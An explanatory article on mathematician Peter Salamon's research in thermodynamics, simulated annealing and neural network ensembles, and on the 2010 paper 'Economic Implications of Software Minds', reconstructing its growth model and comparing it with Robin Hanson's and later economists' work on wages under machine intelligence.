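# Peter Salamon and "Economic Implications of Software Minds" (2010)

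## Peter Salamon's scientific work and his part in the paper

Peter Salamon is an emeritus professor of mathematics at San Diego State University who works on thermodynamics, optimization and mathematical biology. He also co-wrote *Economic Implications of Software Minds* with Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon. The paper, which the Singularity Institute issued on August 10, 2010, is about the economic effects of minds that can be copied.

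A software mind is a mind that runs as a computer program, whether engineers designed it as an artificial intelligence (AI) or derived it from a human brain. Anna Salamon (2011) used the term when she listed two things such minds could do that people cannot: copy themselves, and think faster by moving to faster hardware. An upload, or emulation, is a software mind made by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it. Terms vary by author. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses "digital mind" for the broader class and "upload" only for minds that were originally human.

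The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small research organisation in San Francisco, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become able to improve their own intelligence and quickly surpass humans.

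### Career

Salamon first studied mathematics, earning a bachelor's degree from Lindenwood College in 1971 and a master's from Drexel University in 1972. According to his *Curriculum Vita*, he received his doctorate in chemical physics from the University of Chicago in March 1978. He then held a postdoctoral post in Tel Aviv and spent a visiting year at Arizona State University. He joined San Diego State in August 1980, became a full professor there in 1984, and was later a visitor in Copenhagen, Odense and Heidelberg.

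At Chicago he belonged to the research group of R. Stephen Berry, a chemist whose interests ranged from clusters of molecules to the energy that products consume over their lifetimes. He and Berry later founded a scientific meeting place that grew into the organisation Telluride Science. According to Telluride Science, the Aspen Center for Physics had no room for a thermodynamics workshop in its 1984 programme, so the two men took 18 scientists to Telluride, another Colorado mountain town, and met in the high school. Salamon negotiated for the space, applied for grants and recruited organisers for later workshops. More than 1,400 scientists now attend each year. Telluride Science lists him as its first president until 1987, but his own CV gives 1986 as the end of his term.

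Salamon's CV lists more than 150 refereed papers, including one with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and groups his research under biomathematics, finite-time thermodynamics, and optimization and modelling. In biology, he worked with Mya Breitbart, Forest Rohwer and others on a 2002 study of the genetic material of seawater viruses that nobody had grown in a laboratory. His best-known results, though, are in thermodynamics and in computational methods that use ideas from it.

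### Finite-time thermodynamics

Classical thermodynamics bases its limits on idealized processes that run infinitely slowly. An ideal heat engine reaches its maximum efficiency only if each cycle takes infinitely long, and an engine that slow delivers no power. Real processes have to finish in a limited time, which wastes some of the work that a slower process would have saved. Finite-time thermodynamics is the study of how small that waste can be in a given time and how to run the process to achieve that minimum.

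Salamon and Berry gave a general answer in 1983, in a short paper called *Thermodynamic Length and Dissipated Availability*. "Availability" is the most work that one could extract from a system in its surroundings. The second law of thermodynamics says only that a process cannot lose less than zero of it. Salamon and Berry proved a stricter bound:

availability lost ≥ L² × ε / τ

Here τ (tau) is the time the process takes, and ε (epsilon) is the system's relaxation time, roughly how long it needs to settle after a small disturbance. L is the thermodynamic length of the path from the starting state to the final one, measured in the space of equilibrium states. The second derivatives of the system's energy set the scale of this length, so a path is longer where the system resists change more strongly. Halving the time doubles the minimum loss, and doubling the path length quadruples it. The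 bound is a leading-order result for processes slow enough that the system stays close to equilibrium.

The loss comes from heat flowing across a temperature gap. Suppose someone wants to heat a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 80 °C, in surroundings at 20 °C. If they put it directly in contact with a large bath at 80 °C, the gap is wide and about 20 kilojoules of potential work are lost. Adding an intermediate bath at 48.6 °C reduces the loss to about 10.3 kilojoules, and using ten baths reduces it to about 2.1. The water has to settle at each bath before it moves to the next, so ten baths take roughly ten times as long as one. The loss is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the time, which is the ε/τ in the formula.

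The best temperature for the intermediate bath is slightly below the 50 °C midpoint because the best sequence multiplies the absolute temperature by the same factor at every step, which makes the steps equal in thermodynamic length. More generally, a process loses least when it covers equal thermodynamic distance in each relaxation time.

Engineers face the same trade-off in distillation, where a column separates a mixture in stages and wastes energy at each. The MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research, has a *Peter Salamon* page that lists a 2002 paper on columns that exchange heat along their length. The *Peter Salamon* page in a separate index of computer science publications lists his later work on the subject, including the 2023 paper *More Stages Decrease Dissipation in Irreversible Step Processes*, which states the lesson of the water example as a general claim, and a 2024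 paper on quantum heat engines.

In 1987 Salamon published *A Geometric View of Welfare Gains with Non-Instantaneous Adjustment*. "Welfare gains" is a term from economics, so he had worked on at least one economic question more than twenty years before the paper on software minds.

### Simulated annealing

Salamon worked on how to run simulated annealing well. This method finds good solutions to problems that have too many possible answers to check, such as finding the shortest route through several hundred cities. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced it in 1983, by analogy with the slow cooling that lets a metal settle into an orderly crystal.

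The program starts with an answer and proposes a small random change to it. It accepts any change that improves the answer, but it still accepts a change that makes the answer worse by an amount E with probability exp(−E/T), where T acts as a temperature. For E = 1, the probability is 37% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 0.2. The program starts with a high T and lowers it as it runs.

A program that never accepted a worse answer would stop at the first one that no small change could improve, however poor it was. A problem might have two such stopping points, with scores of 1 and 0, where lower is better, and a single answer between them with a score of 2. To leave the worse stopping point, the program has to accept an increase of 1. At T = 1 it does so in about one of every three attempts, but it also leaves the better point fairly often, and in the long run it spends only about 73% of its stopping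 time there. At T = 0.2 the long-run figure is above 99%, but the program needs about 148 attempts, on average, to leave the worse point. In a problem with many barriers, it may never run long enough to reach its long-run figure.

The search therefore needs high temperatures to move and low temperatures to choose well, and the practical question is how quickly to go from one to the other. As with heating the water, the problem is to take a system from one condition to another in limited time while keeping it near equilibrium. In 1988 Salamon, James Nulton and colleagues applied the thermodynamic answer directly. Their schedule lowers the temperature at constant thermodynamic speed, which in practice means that the average cost of the current answers stays a fixed number of standard deviations away from its equilibrium value. Cooling slows down where the costs fluctuate widely or the search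 takes long to settle, and speeds up elsewhere. A programmer has to estimate the fluctuations and the settling time while the search runs, which a fixed schedule doesn't require.

A related problem is how to divide a fixed amount of computer time among searches. MaRDI portal's list includes a 1990 paper on the best number of parallel searches, *Optimal Ensemble Size for Parallel Implementations of Simulated Annealing*. If a long search finds the best answer 60% of the time, and a search one-fifth as long finds it 30% of the time, five short searches are better, since at least one of them succeeds 83% of the time. If the short search succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 23%, and the single long search is better. Salamon, Paolo Sibani and Richard Frost later wrote a book on the whole method, *Facts, Conjectures, and Improvements for Simulated Annealing*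 (2002).

### Neural network ensembles

Also in 1990, Lars Kai Hansen and Salamon published *Neural Network Ensembles*, an early and influential paper in machine learning. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. Researchers usually trained several networks and kept only the one that did best on test data. Hansen and Salamon proposed keeping them all and combining their outputs by vote.

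If three networks each misclassify 20% of cases and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is wrong when exactly two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, or when all three are, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. The total is 10.4%, about half the error of a single network. With five networks it is 5.8%, and with eleven about 1.2%. Voting helps only if the members are right more often than not. In a two-way choice, three independent networks that are each wrong 60% of the time are wrong 65% of the time together.

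The weak point is the assumption that the networks err independently. Training a network is itself a search that can end at many different solutions, so networks that start from different random weights err on different cases. Voting helps for this reason, and it would gain nothing with identical copies of a single network. But some cases are hard for every network. Suppose that all three networks get the same 10% of cases wrong and fail independently on the rest, with each network's overall error still at 20%. The vote is then wrong 13.1% of the time instead of 10.4%, and adding more networks cannot bring the figure below 10%.

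Salamon continued to work on machine learning. He published on the dynamics of supervised learning in 1993, and in 2022 and 2023 on how much confidence to place in a program's classifications. None of this work dealt with minds in the sense of the 2010 paper. The 1990 networks were small programs that sorted inputs into categories.

### Salamon and the 2010 paper

Three of the paper's four authors had clear ties to the Singularity Institute. Anna Salamon was on its research staff, and a conference host introduced her in 2009 as one of its latest additions. Kaas was a visiting fellow. Rayhawk co-wrote a 2009 conference paper on forecasting AI with Anna Salamon. All three co-wrote the institute's 2010 statement of its aims with Yudkowsky, but Peter Salamon did not.

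The fourth author is probably the San Diego mathematician, but the evidence is indirect. The name matches, and the mathematician's record already included economics and neural networks. Sotala's reference list and the *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a reading list that runs from 1863 to 2012, both give the paper's four authors and date but no affiliations. Salamon's CV does not mention the paper, but it gives only a total for his publications, not their titles. The MaRDI portal's list also omits it, which is unsurprising because the portal indexes mathematical literature and the paper is a report from a small institute.

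It is not known how the four divided the work, and their names are in alphabetical order (Kaas, Rayhawk, Salamon, Salamon), which doesn't indicate who did what. Nothing on record shows that Peter Salamon, the mathematician among them, supplied the mathematics, or that he applied ideas from his research on the losses caused by hurrying physical processes to economic growth.

His views on the dangers of AI are also undocumented. The CV does not mention the subject, and the institute's statement, which his three co-authors signed, is evidence only of their views.

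## The paper's argument: what happens to growth when minds can be manufactured

*Economic Implications of Software Minds* adds one assumption to a well-known model of economic growth. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported on the authors' talk in October 2010 and described the original model as the one the economist Paul Romer had published twenty years earlier. The added assumption is that once technology passes a certain level, new physical capital (machines, buildings and computers) also creates human capital (the skill and knowledge of workers). Growth then accelerates until the equations reach infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Sandberg added that the result holds even with diminishing returns.

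The paper, which MIRI lists in the proceedings of a 2010 conference, deals with digital minds that can be copied, and brain scanning is not its main subject. Sotala contrasts it with Robin Hanson's earlier work on uploads because of this more general scope. The equations for the 2010 model are reconstructed here from Sandberg's description and Romer's article, and may differ in detail from the originals.

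### Romer's model

In Robert Solow's exogenous growth model of 1956, technology improves at a rate that the economist sets from outside the model. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer built an endogenous model, where technology advances because people inside the economy work on it, often for profit. He treated technology as a stock of instructions for turning raw materials into useful things. These instructions are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use them at once at almost no extra cost.

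Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 disks a year. With a second factory and another 100 workers, it can make twice as much storage without redesigning the disk. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte disk, it would make three times as much storage. Ideas therefore give an economy increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs, including ideas, more than doubles the output.

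Skills are different. A person who can add is in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Romer therefore kept ideas (A) and human capital (H) apart, and assumed that research combines them:

dA/dt = d × H × A

The left side is the rate at which new ideas appear, H is the human capital at work in research, and d is a constant for how productive research is. A, the stock of ideas, appears on the right because researchers build on earlier discoveries, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago. If d × H equals 0.02, the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year, and doubling the human capital in research raises that growth to 4%.

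Growth in this model is steady because H is constant. Romer held H constant largely for mathematical convenience, but he also argued that it must eventually reach a ceiling, because each person has a limited number of years to learn and their skills disappear when they die.

### When capital produces minds

A software mind removes that limit. Its skill is a computer file, and Romer listed software among the things that outlast the people who made them. Running the file still takes a computer, so a working software mind, like a person, can't be in two places at once, but a factory can make more computers. Sotala notes that a child needs two to three decades before doing productive work and costs between $216,000 and $252,000 to raise over 18 years in the United States, while another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it.

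The threshold in Sandberg's description is presumably the point where such minds exist and the hardware is cheap enough to be worth buying. In 2010 nobody could predict with any confidence when that would be. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate that an upload would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations per second to run in real time. On the trends of the time, a million dollars would first buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044. Estimates for artificial minds that don't imitate the brain went as low as the capacity of an ordinary computer.

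Below the threshold, H is the human research workforce, H₀. Above it, each unit of physical capital K adds a certain amount c of human capital. In the reconstruction, ideas and capital then grow as follows:

dA/dt = d × (H₀ + cK) × A

dK/dt = s × Y

Y is the economy's output and s is the share that people save and invest. Investment adds computers, the computers run more minds, and the minds produce ideas faster. Better ideas raise the output of every worker and machine, which leaves more to invest. In Romer's original model, ideas also raised output and investment, but investment did not add to research, because machines could not work as researchers.

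Growth rises gradually after the threshold is crossed. If software minds at first add 1% to the research workforce, the stock of ideas, which had grown by 2% a year, grows by 2.02%. When there are as many software minds as human researchers, the rate is 4%, and when there are nine times as many, it is 20%. The ratio of software minds to human researchers keeps rising because the capital that runs the minds is itself growing faster.

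In Romer's steady state, capital grows in step with ideas. If it went on doing so, the number of software minds would be proportional to A, and the first equation would approach dA/dt = constant × A². A simpler equation, used here purely as an illustration, shows what difference the exponent makes:

dx/dt = 0.03 × x^(1+e)

Here x is the size of the economy, which starts at 1. Growth starts at 3% a year in every case, and e measures how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

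| Year | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | no solution |
| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 | no solution |

With e = 0, growth stays at 3% forever. With e = 0.5, the economy becomes infinite after about 67 years, and with e = 1, after about 33. When e = 1, the first tenfold increase takes 30 years, the next three years, and the one after that less than four months. For the first 15 years, though, the three economies are hard to tell apart.

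### Earlier models with the same feedback

Others had studied this kind of feedback before 2010. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which people play the role of software minds. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and population would become infinite at a finite date. Kremer found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for much of history, but the pattern broke down around 1970. One explanation Sandberg reports is that parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each, so extra wealth no longer produced extra people. With software minds, extra wealth would again produce extra minds, because a company that profits from one has good reason to buy another.

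Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, applied the same reasoning to computer science in 1985. In his model, the research community consists of a fixed number of people plus as many machines as its budget will buy, and computers improve faster as the community grows. He also saw that copying a trained machine would spread the high cost of training it. According to Sandberg, the model reaches infinity less than five years after machines come close to human ability. With a tenth of the spending, this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22, so even a 99% cut delays it by less than two decades. But Solomonoff's equations cover only one research field and assume that no other obstacles arise.

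No economy can become infinite. Some growth theorists have therefore required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date, and also that knowledge, traced backwards, not start from zero at a finite date. In the illustrative equation, only e = 0 meets both conditions, which leaves steady exponential growth. Sandberg rejected this reasoning because it demands that a simple model be right for all time. The equations of gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these as a sign of where the theory stops applying. On his reading, a finite-time singularity means that, some time before that date, the economy will change into something else or a factor missing from the model will take over. The model can still describe the years of acceleration correctly.

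### How strong the feedback has to be

Whether the result holds with diminishing returns depends on where the returns diminish and by how much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a general condition in a January 2026 note, *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. The condition goes back to a 2019 chapter on AI and growth by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which contained a faulty proof. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones suspected that a cleaner proof existed, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and published its answer.

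Four numbers matter. A 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises output by σ%, and a 1% increase in capital raises output by α%. In research, 1% more capital raises the flow of new ideas by β%, and 1% more existing ideas raises it by φ%. The note treats α and β as the shares of tasks that machines have taken over in production and in research. With α and φ both below 1, growth explodes if

σ × β > (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

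The condition comes from following one trip round the loop. Extra ideas raise output and so investment, but each further unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Allowing for this, the effect of ideas on capital has a strength of σ/(1 − α). Extra capital then speeds up research, with a strength of β/(1 − φ). The product of the two strengths is the gain of the loop. If the gain is below 1, each round is weaker than the last and the feedback fades. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, each round is stronger and the solution reaches infinity in finite time. Wear on machines doesn't change the condition, because it grows only in proportion to the capital stock and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

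For example, if α is 1/3 and σ is 2/3, the first strength is 1. With β at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, the gain is 0.6 and growth doesn't explode. Raising φ to 0.8 increases the gain to 1.5, and growth explodes. Whenever σ equals 1 − α, as here, the condition for explosive growth reduces to β + φ > 1. Sandberg's overview gives the same condition for a model with capital in research and a constant population.

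Romer's equation has φ = 1. As φ approaches 1, the second strength grows without limit, so any β above zero is enough for an explosion. This is because with φ = 1 the *growth rate* of ideas depends only on the resources in research, and if some of those resources are capital, the growth rate rises for as long as capital does. Diminishing returns to capital, in the factory or in the laboratory, can delay the explosion but not prevent it. Sandberg's remark about diminishing returns is therefore correct for a model that keeps Romer's assumption about ideas, but it depends heavily on that assumption.

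Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose φ = 1 because it made the algebra simple and because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were running out. If they were, he pointed out, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He added that theory alone could not settle which was true. Sandberg mentions a much more pessimistic view known as Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the money spent. Exponentially rising budgets would then yield first-rate discoveries at a constant rate, although lesser findings might grow as fast as spending.

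Growth can explode in the 2010 model without φ = 1, provided that software minds can fully replace researchers. In the reconstruction, research output is proportional to H, and once software minds far outnumber people, H is proportional to K. That makes β equal to 1, and with σ equal to 1 − α the condition becomes φ > 0, so growth explodes if earlier discoveries help later researchers at all. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that β is only 0.75, φ has to exceed 0.25. Software minds would also do skilled work outside research, which raises α and makes an explosion easier still. The result therefore depends more on the claim that minds can be manufactured than on Romer's φ = 1, and the argument is weakest if software minds can do only part of a researcher's job.

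### Objections and evidence

The Foundation for American Innovation objects in *The Limits to Explosive Growth* that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. Once AI replaces all human labour, output in these models depends only on inputs that investment can increase. Growth eventually fades if returns to those inputs diminish even slightly, while output goes to infinity if returns increase even slightly. The foundation considers diminishing returns close to a fundamental principle of economics, so it expects growth to fade.

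A tiny change in the exponent e decides the distant future but makes much less difference over the next hundred years. In the illustrative equation, an economy with e = 0.05 becomes infinite after 667 years, while the growth rate of one with e = −0.05 keeps falling forever. After a century, the first has grown 26-fold and the second 16-fold, compared with 20-fold under perfectly steady growth. Anyone alive today would see an explosion only if e were well above zero. The knife-edge objection also applies to ordinary growth theory, because Romer's steady growth requires φ to be exactly 1, so it is as much a reason to doubt that growth will stay constant as to doubt that it will explode.

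Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If some essential tasks resist automation, they hold back the whole economy however cheap everything else becomes. Aghion and his co-authors call these bottlenecks Baumol effects, after the economist William Baumol. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that shows how severe they can be. If a fraction f of a job can be speeded up n times and the rest can't, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. Suppose that software minds take over 90% of the work in a research project and the remaining 10% consists of experiments that take as long as they always did. The project goes 5.3 times faster if the minds work ten times faster, and 9.9 times faster if they work a thousand times faster. It can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the minds work.

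In Jones's equations, by contrast, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so with β = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in capital raises the flow of ideas about 500-fold. The difference between 500 and 9.9 comes entirely from how the tasks combine, and research projects probably differ in this respect. A mathematician can often try another approach while waiting for a result, but a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. Even under Amdahl's law, research at ten times its present speed would be an enormous change, but it would not be a finite-time singularity unless the minds also found ways to automate the last 10%.

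In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether an economic singularity was approaching. He too thought the outcome depended on how easily information could substitute for conventional inputs, and he looked for signs such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His results are now dated, since the data come from before AI systems could do research. His tests were also never a strong test of the 2010 argument, because in that argument growth stays ordinary until technology passes the threshold.

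Sotala says the time needed to build computers is one thing that could halt a runaway improvement in speed. Better programs avoid this delay because they get more work out of existing computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) therefore separate software from hardware in their model of AI and growth. They start from a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that millions of automated researchers could compress ten years of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

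Fully automating AI research is not enough by itself to cause an explosion in progress. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, the stock of computers stays fixed, and software twice as good does twice as much research on the same machines. If 1% more research effort produces λ% more progress, software quality S improves at a rate proportional to S^(λ+φ), with φ defined as before. With λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2, and progress explodes without any new computers. If earlier improvements have used up the easy ones, so that φ is −0.5, the exponent is 0.2 and the software's percentage growth rate falls over time, even though AI does all the work.

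## Wages and copying: the paper beside Robin Hanson's economics of uploads

An economy that can manufacture skilled workers may grow quickly while each worker's labour loses value. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, studied this effect in the 1990s. He expected much lower wages and much greater total wealth.

### Copying until the wage stops falling

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that copying a brain is easier than designing an intelligence. Researchers would need a good model of small parts of the brain, such as synapses or cells, but not an understanding of how the whole produces thought, just as a programmer can move a program to a new type of computer without understanding how the program works.

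Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether copies of her exist. Somebody offers to lend the money for a copy's computer and body. The copy would start with no possessions and repay the loan out of its earnings. She agrees to each new copy as long as the earnings left after repayment would give it a life worth living. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers lawyers' wages, so she stops only when the next copy would earn too little for that.

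Even if most uploads refuse such an offer, the few capable ones who accept can be copied to supply as many lawyers as the market will take, unless they band together to limit their numbers. The wage falls to roughly the lowest that any of them will accept. There are more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession.

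People could do the same by having more children, but for the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population. Hanson thought that natural selection would eventually favour people who want very large families, but only over many generations. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories make computers, and each copy starts with the preferences of its original. Lenders would also look for candidates willing to work for very little, who would be the most likely to repay. So wages would soon fall even if most people were reluctant to live cheaply. But he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because families of copies that invested in skills, or in whatever leisure kept them productive, would outgrow families that only made as many copies as they could.

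Several things could slow the fall in wages. Copies of one person think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative work. Most jobs take time to learn from colleagues, and early uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors. A family of copies might also limit its own numbers and charge well above its running costs to recover the cost of training, as software companies do. The wage argument depends on competition, so a family with no close rival could keep its pay high until somebody trained one.

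The cost of a copy limits what a human worker can be paid. Suppose, for example, that a copy does a worker's job for $100,000 a year and that this cost halves every two years. An employer will then pay a person at most $50,000 for the same work after two years, $25,000 after four and $12,500 after six, even if the person is as skilled as ever.

### Why wages could rise first

Machines have mostly raised wages so far. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) explains both this rise and a later fall with one model. It places every job on a line, ordered by how much better people are at it than computers. Computers do the jobs at one end, people do the rest, and the border moves as computers get cheaper. All the jobs complement one another, so better work on either side of the border makes the work on the other side more valuable.

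A person's wage in this model is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. While computers do few jobs, that share hardly falls and output climbs, so wages rise. Hanson gives a mid-transition case in which people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person rises to about 2.25 times what it was, but people's share of the jobs drops to a third of what it was, so the wage falls by about a quarter.

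Once computers can do nearly everything, wages follow the price of computers. A machine's yearly earnings have to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. With a constant interest rate, both are proportional to the price. When the price halves, so do the machine's earnings and the pay of a person who does the same work. Wages can keep rising only if people's advantage over computers has no upper limit, so that there is always some harder job at which they are further ahead.

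The simplest version of the model gives figures for growth. Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. He ignored wear on equipment and the time it takes to build. With his other settings, the formula is

growth = (1% + 1.5% × h + 34.7% × m) / (0.5 − m)

Here h measures the importance of human labour in production and m the importance of computers. Without machine intelligence, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. When machines take over all the labour, h drops to zero, m rises to 0.27, and growth is 45% a year. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine minds doubles faster, about every ten months, so output per mind keeps falling.

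Nearly all of this increase comes from the assumption about computer prices. If those prices stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3% with machine intelligence and 2.9% without it, and wages would level off instead of collapsing. Hanson called his estimates conservative because his model assumes that technology improves at fixed rates and that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. But the estimates also require computer prices to keep halving every two years indefinitely, which is not a conservative assumption.

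He also tried an endogenous version, where technology improves with experience. General technology improves as the economy's total past output grows, and computers get cheaper as more are built. With settings that match ordinary growth, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241, with computers taking over the difference, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. In the main model, the same change cuts it only to 14 years. Lowering h to 0.24 removes the steady solution, and growth keeps accelerating. The model is this sensitive because computer prices respond so strongly to experience that each addition to m counts about nine times.

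### Hanson's later work and Caplan's criticism

Hanson's later forecasts were bolder. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to Sotala, Hanson expected billions of digital minds to live in the volume of one skyscraper and pay rents too high for most humans. He presented the scenario again in a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which emulations displace people in most jobs, perhaps within a century, and the economy may double every few weeks. An economy that doubles every four weeks grows about 8,000-fold in a year, far faster than in the main 1998 model.

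Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, criticised the book on Econlib (2016). He accepted the technology for the sake of argument but thought Hanson had not reasoned rigorously from it. His first criticism was that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson had set aside questions such as whether an emulation is conscious, or is the same person as the original, to concentrate on what a society of emulations would be like.

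The wage argument does not depend on whether uploads feel anything, because an employer pays for the work either way. Hanson's claim that nearly everyone could gain is easier to challenge. In 1994 he argued that heavily copied uploads would not regret their poverty, since they prefer many poor copies to a single rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. If uploads feel nothing, nobody enjoys those lives. If they do feel something, one person's consent is weak evidence that a million copies are living well, especially when lenders chose that person for accepting a hard life.

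### Wages in the 2010 model

Unlike the 1994 essay, the 1998 model covers any machine that can do a person's work and treats uploading as one way to build it, so its scope is close to that of the 2010 paper. The type of mind matters most for the lower limit on wages. An upload may refuse to work for less than some minimum wage, which selection then has to lower. If a designed mind has no such minimum, its hardware and energy costs set the limit from the start.

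The largest difference is the source of technological progress. In Hanson's main model it arrives at a fixed rate, so growth jumps to a higher level and stays there. In the 2010 model it comes from the software minds' own research, so growth keeps accelerating. Hanson's endogenous version, from twelve years earlier, has similar runaway growth, but its progress comes from production experience, not research.

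Sandberg's account of the 2010 talk and Sotala's brief description of the paper deal with growth and copying, not with wages or ownership. The wage limit described here is an inference from the reconstructed equations, not a claim by the paper's four authors. In those equations, each unit of capital comes with c units of human capital. If investors require a yearly return of r, competition keeps the pay for one unit of human capital at or below r/c. For example, if a software mind needs $500,000 of equipment and investors require 10% a year, a person with the same skills can earn at most $50,000 a year, ignoring energy and wear.

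Copying puts a ceiling on wages, but that ceiling need not fall. If a mind always needs the same amount of equipment, and faster growth raises investors' required return to 20%, the ceiling rises to $100,000. If better technology cuts the cost of the equipment to $50,000, the ceiling is $10,000 even at the higher return. Lowering the ceiling takes cheaper hardware, or software that needs less of it. The reconstructed model keeps c constant, so it does not imply Hanson's collapse in wages unless ideas also make minds cheaper to run.

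### Comparative advantage

A standard objection to forecasts of mass unemployment is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo. Even if machines are better than people at everything, they are not better by the same factor at every task, so both sides gain if people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose that in an hour a software mind can write 50 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. An hour of the person's cooking saves the mind 12 minutes, in which it can write 10 more reports, so the person is worth employing as a cook even though the mind cooks five times as fast.

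The person can have a comparative advantage in a job that doesn't pay enough to live on. Nobody will pay more for that hour of work than the cost of the 12 minutes of machine time it saves. If machine time costs $20 an hour, the hour pays at most $4, and if cheaper copying cuts the cost to $2, it pays at most 40 cents. Hanson accepted that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines can subsist on less. He also mentioned that robotics researchers compare workers to horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. Horses could still pull carts after that, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

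The objection is stronger while computing power is scarce. If the mind could use those 12 minutes for something very valuable, the person's help is also valuable, and employers will pay well for it. Mass copying weakens this protection of the person's wage by adding minds until the most valuable work is all being done.

### Recent work on wages and ownership

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, derives a similar ceiling on wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, meaning what that power could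 earn elsewhere. This opportunity cost equals Hanson's cost of a machine if factories can build as many computers as investors want, and exceeds it while chips are scarce.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income approaches zero, which can happen even if wages hold steady. If a country's total wages stay at $10 trillion while its income grows from $20 trillion to $2,000 trillion, labour's share drops from 50% to 0.5%. In his model, each extra unit of computing power eventually adds the same amount to output, so computing power does not lose value as it becomes plentiful. Wages therefore keep falling only if machines need less and less computing power to reproduce a person's work.

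Some jobs may have no machine substitute because customers want a person to do them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, calls goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement the relational sector. Hanson allowed for such jobs in 1998. If they keep h at 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. The drop in h from 0.25 to 0.05 would cut wages by four-fifths at any given level of output, but at the new growth rate of about 30% a year per person, wages would recover in five to six years. That recovery requires customers to keep spending a steady share of their growing incomes on human service. Uploads would test that preference more than other machines would, because they would behave like people and remember having been people.

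Everyone else would depend on income from property. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that full automation could push wages below subsistence and still make most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and so has a stake in the conclusion. Hanson made the same case in 1994, provided people owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. He suggested that workers sell part of their future wages in advance and invest the money.

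In Hanson's main model, wages halve every two years and investment income doubles every 18 months, so people with no investments never regain their lost income, and even people who own some may wait years. For someone who starts with $50,000 in wages and $1,000 from investments, total income falls to about $18,500 after four and a half years and doesn't return to $51,000 until more than eight years after the start. That assumes the person never has to sell the investments to cover expenses while income is low.

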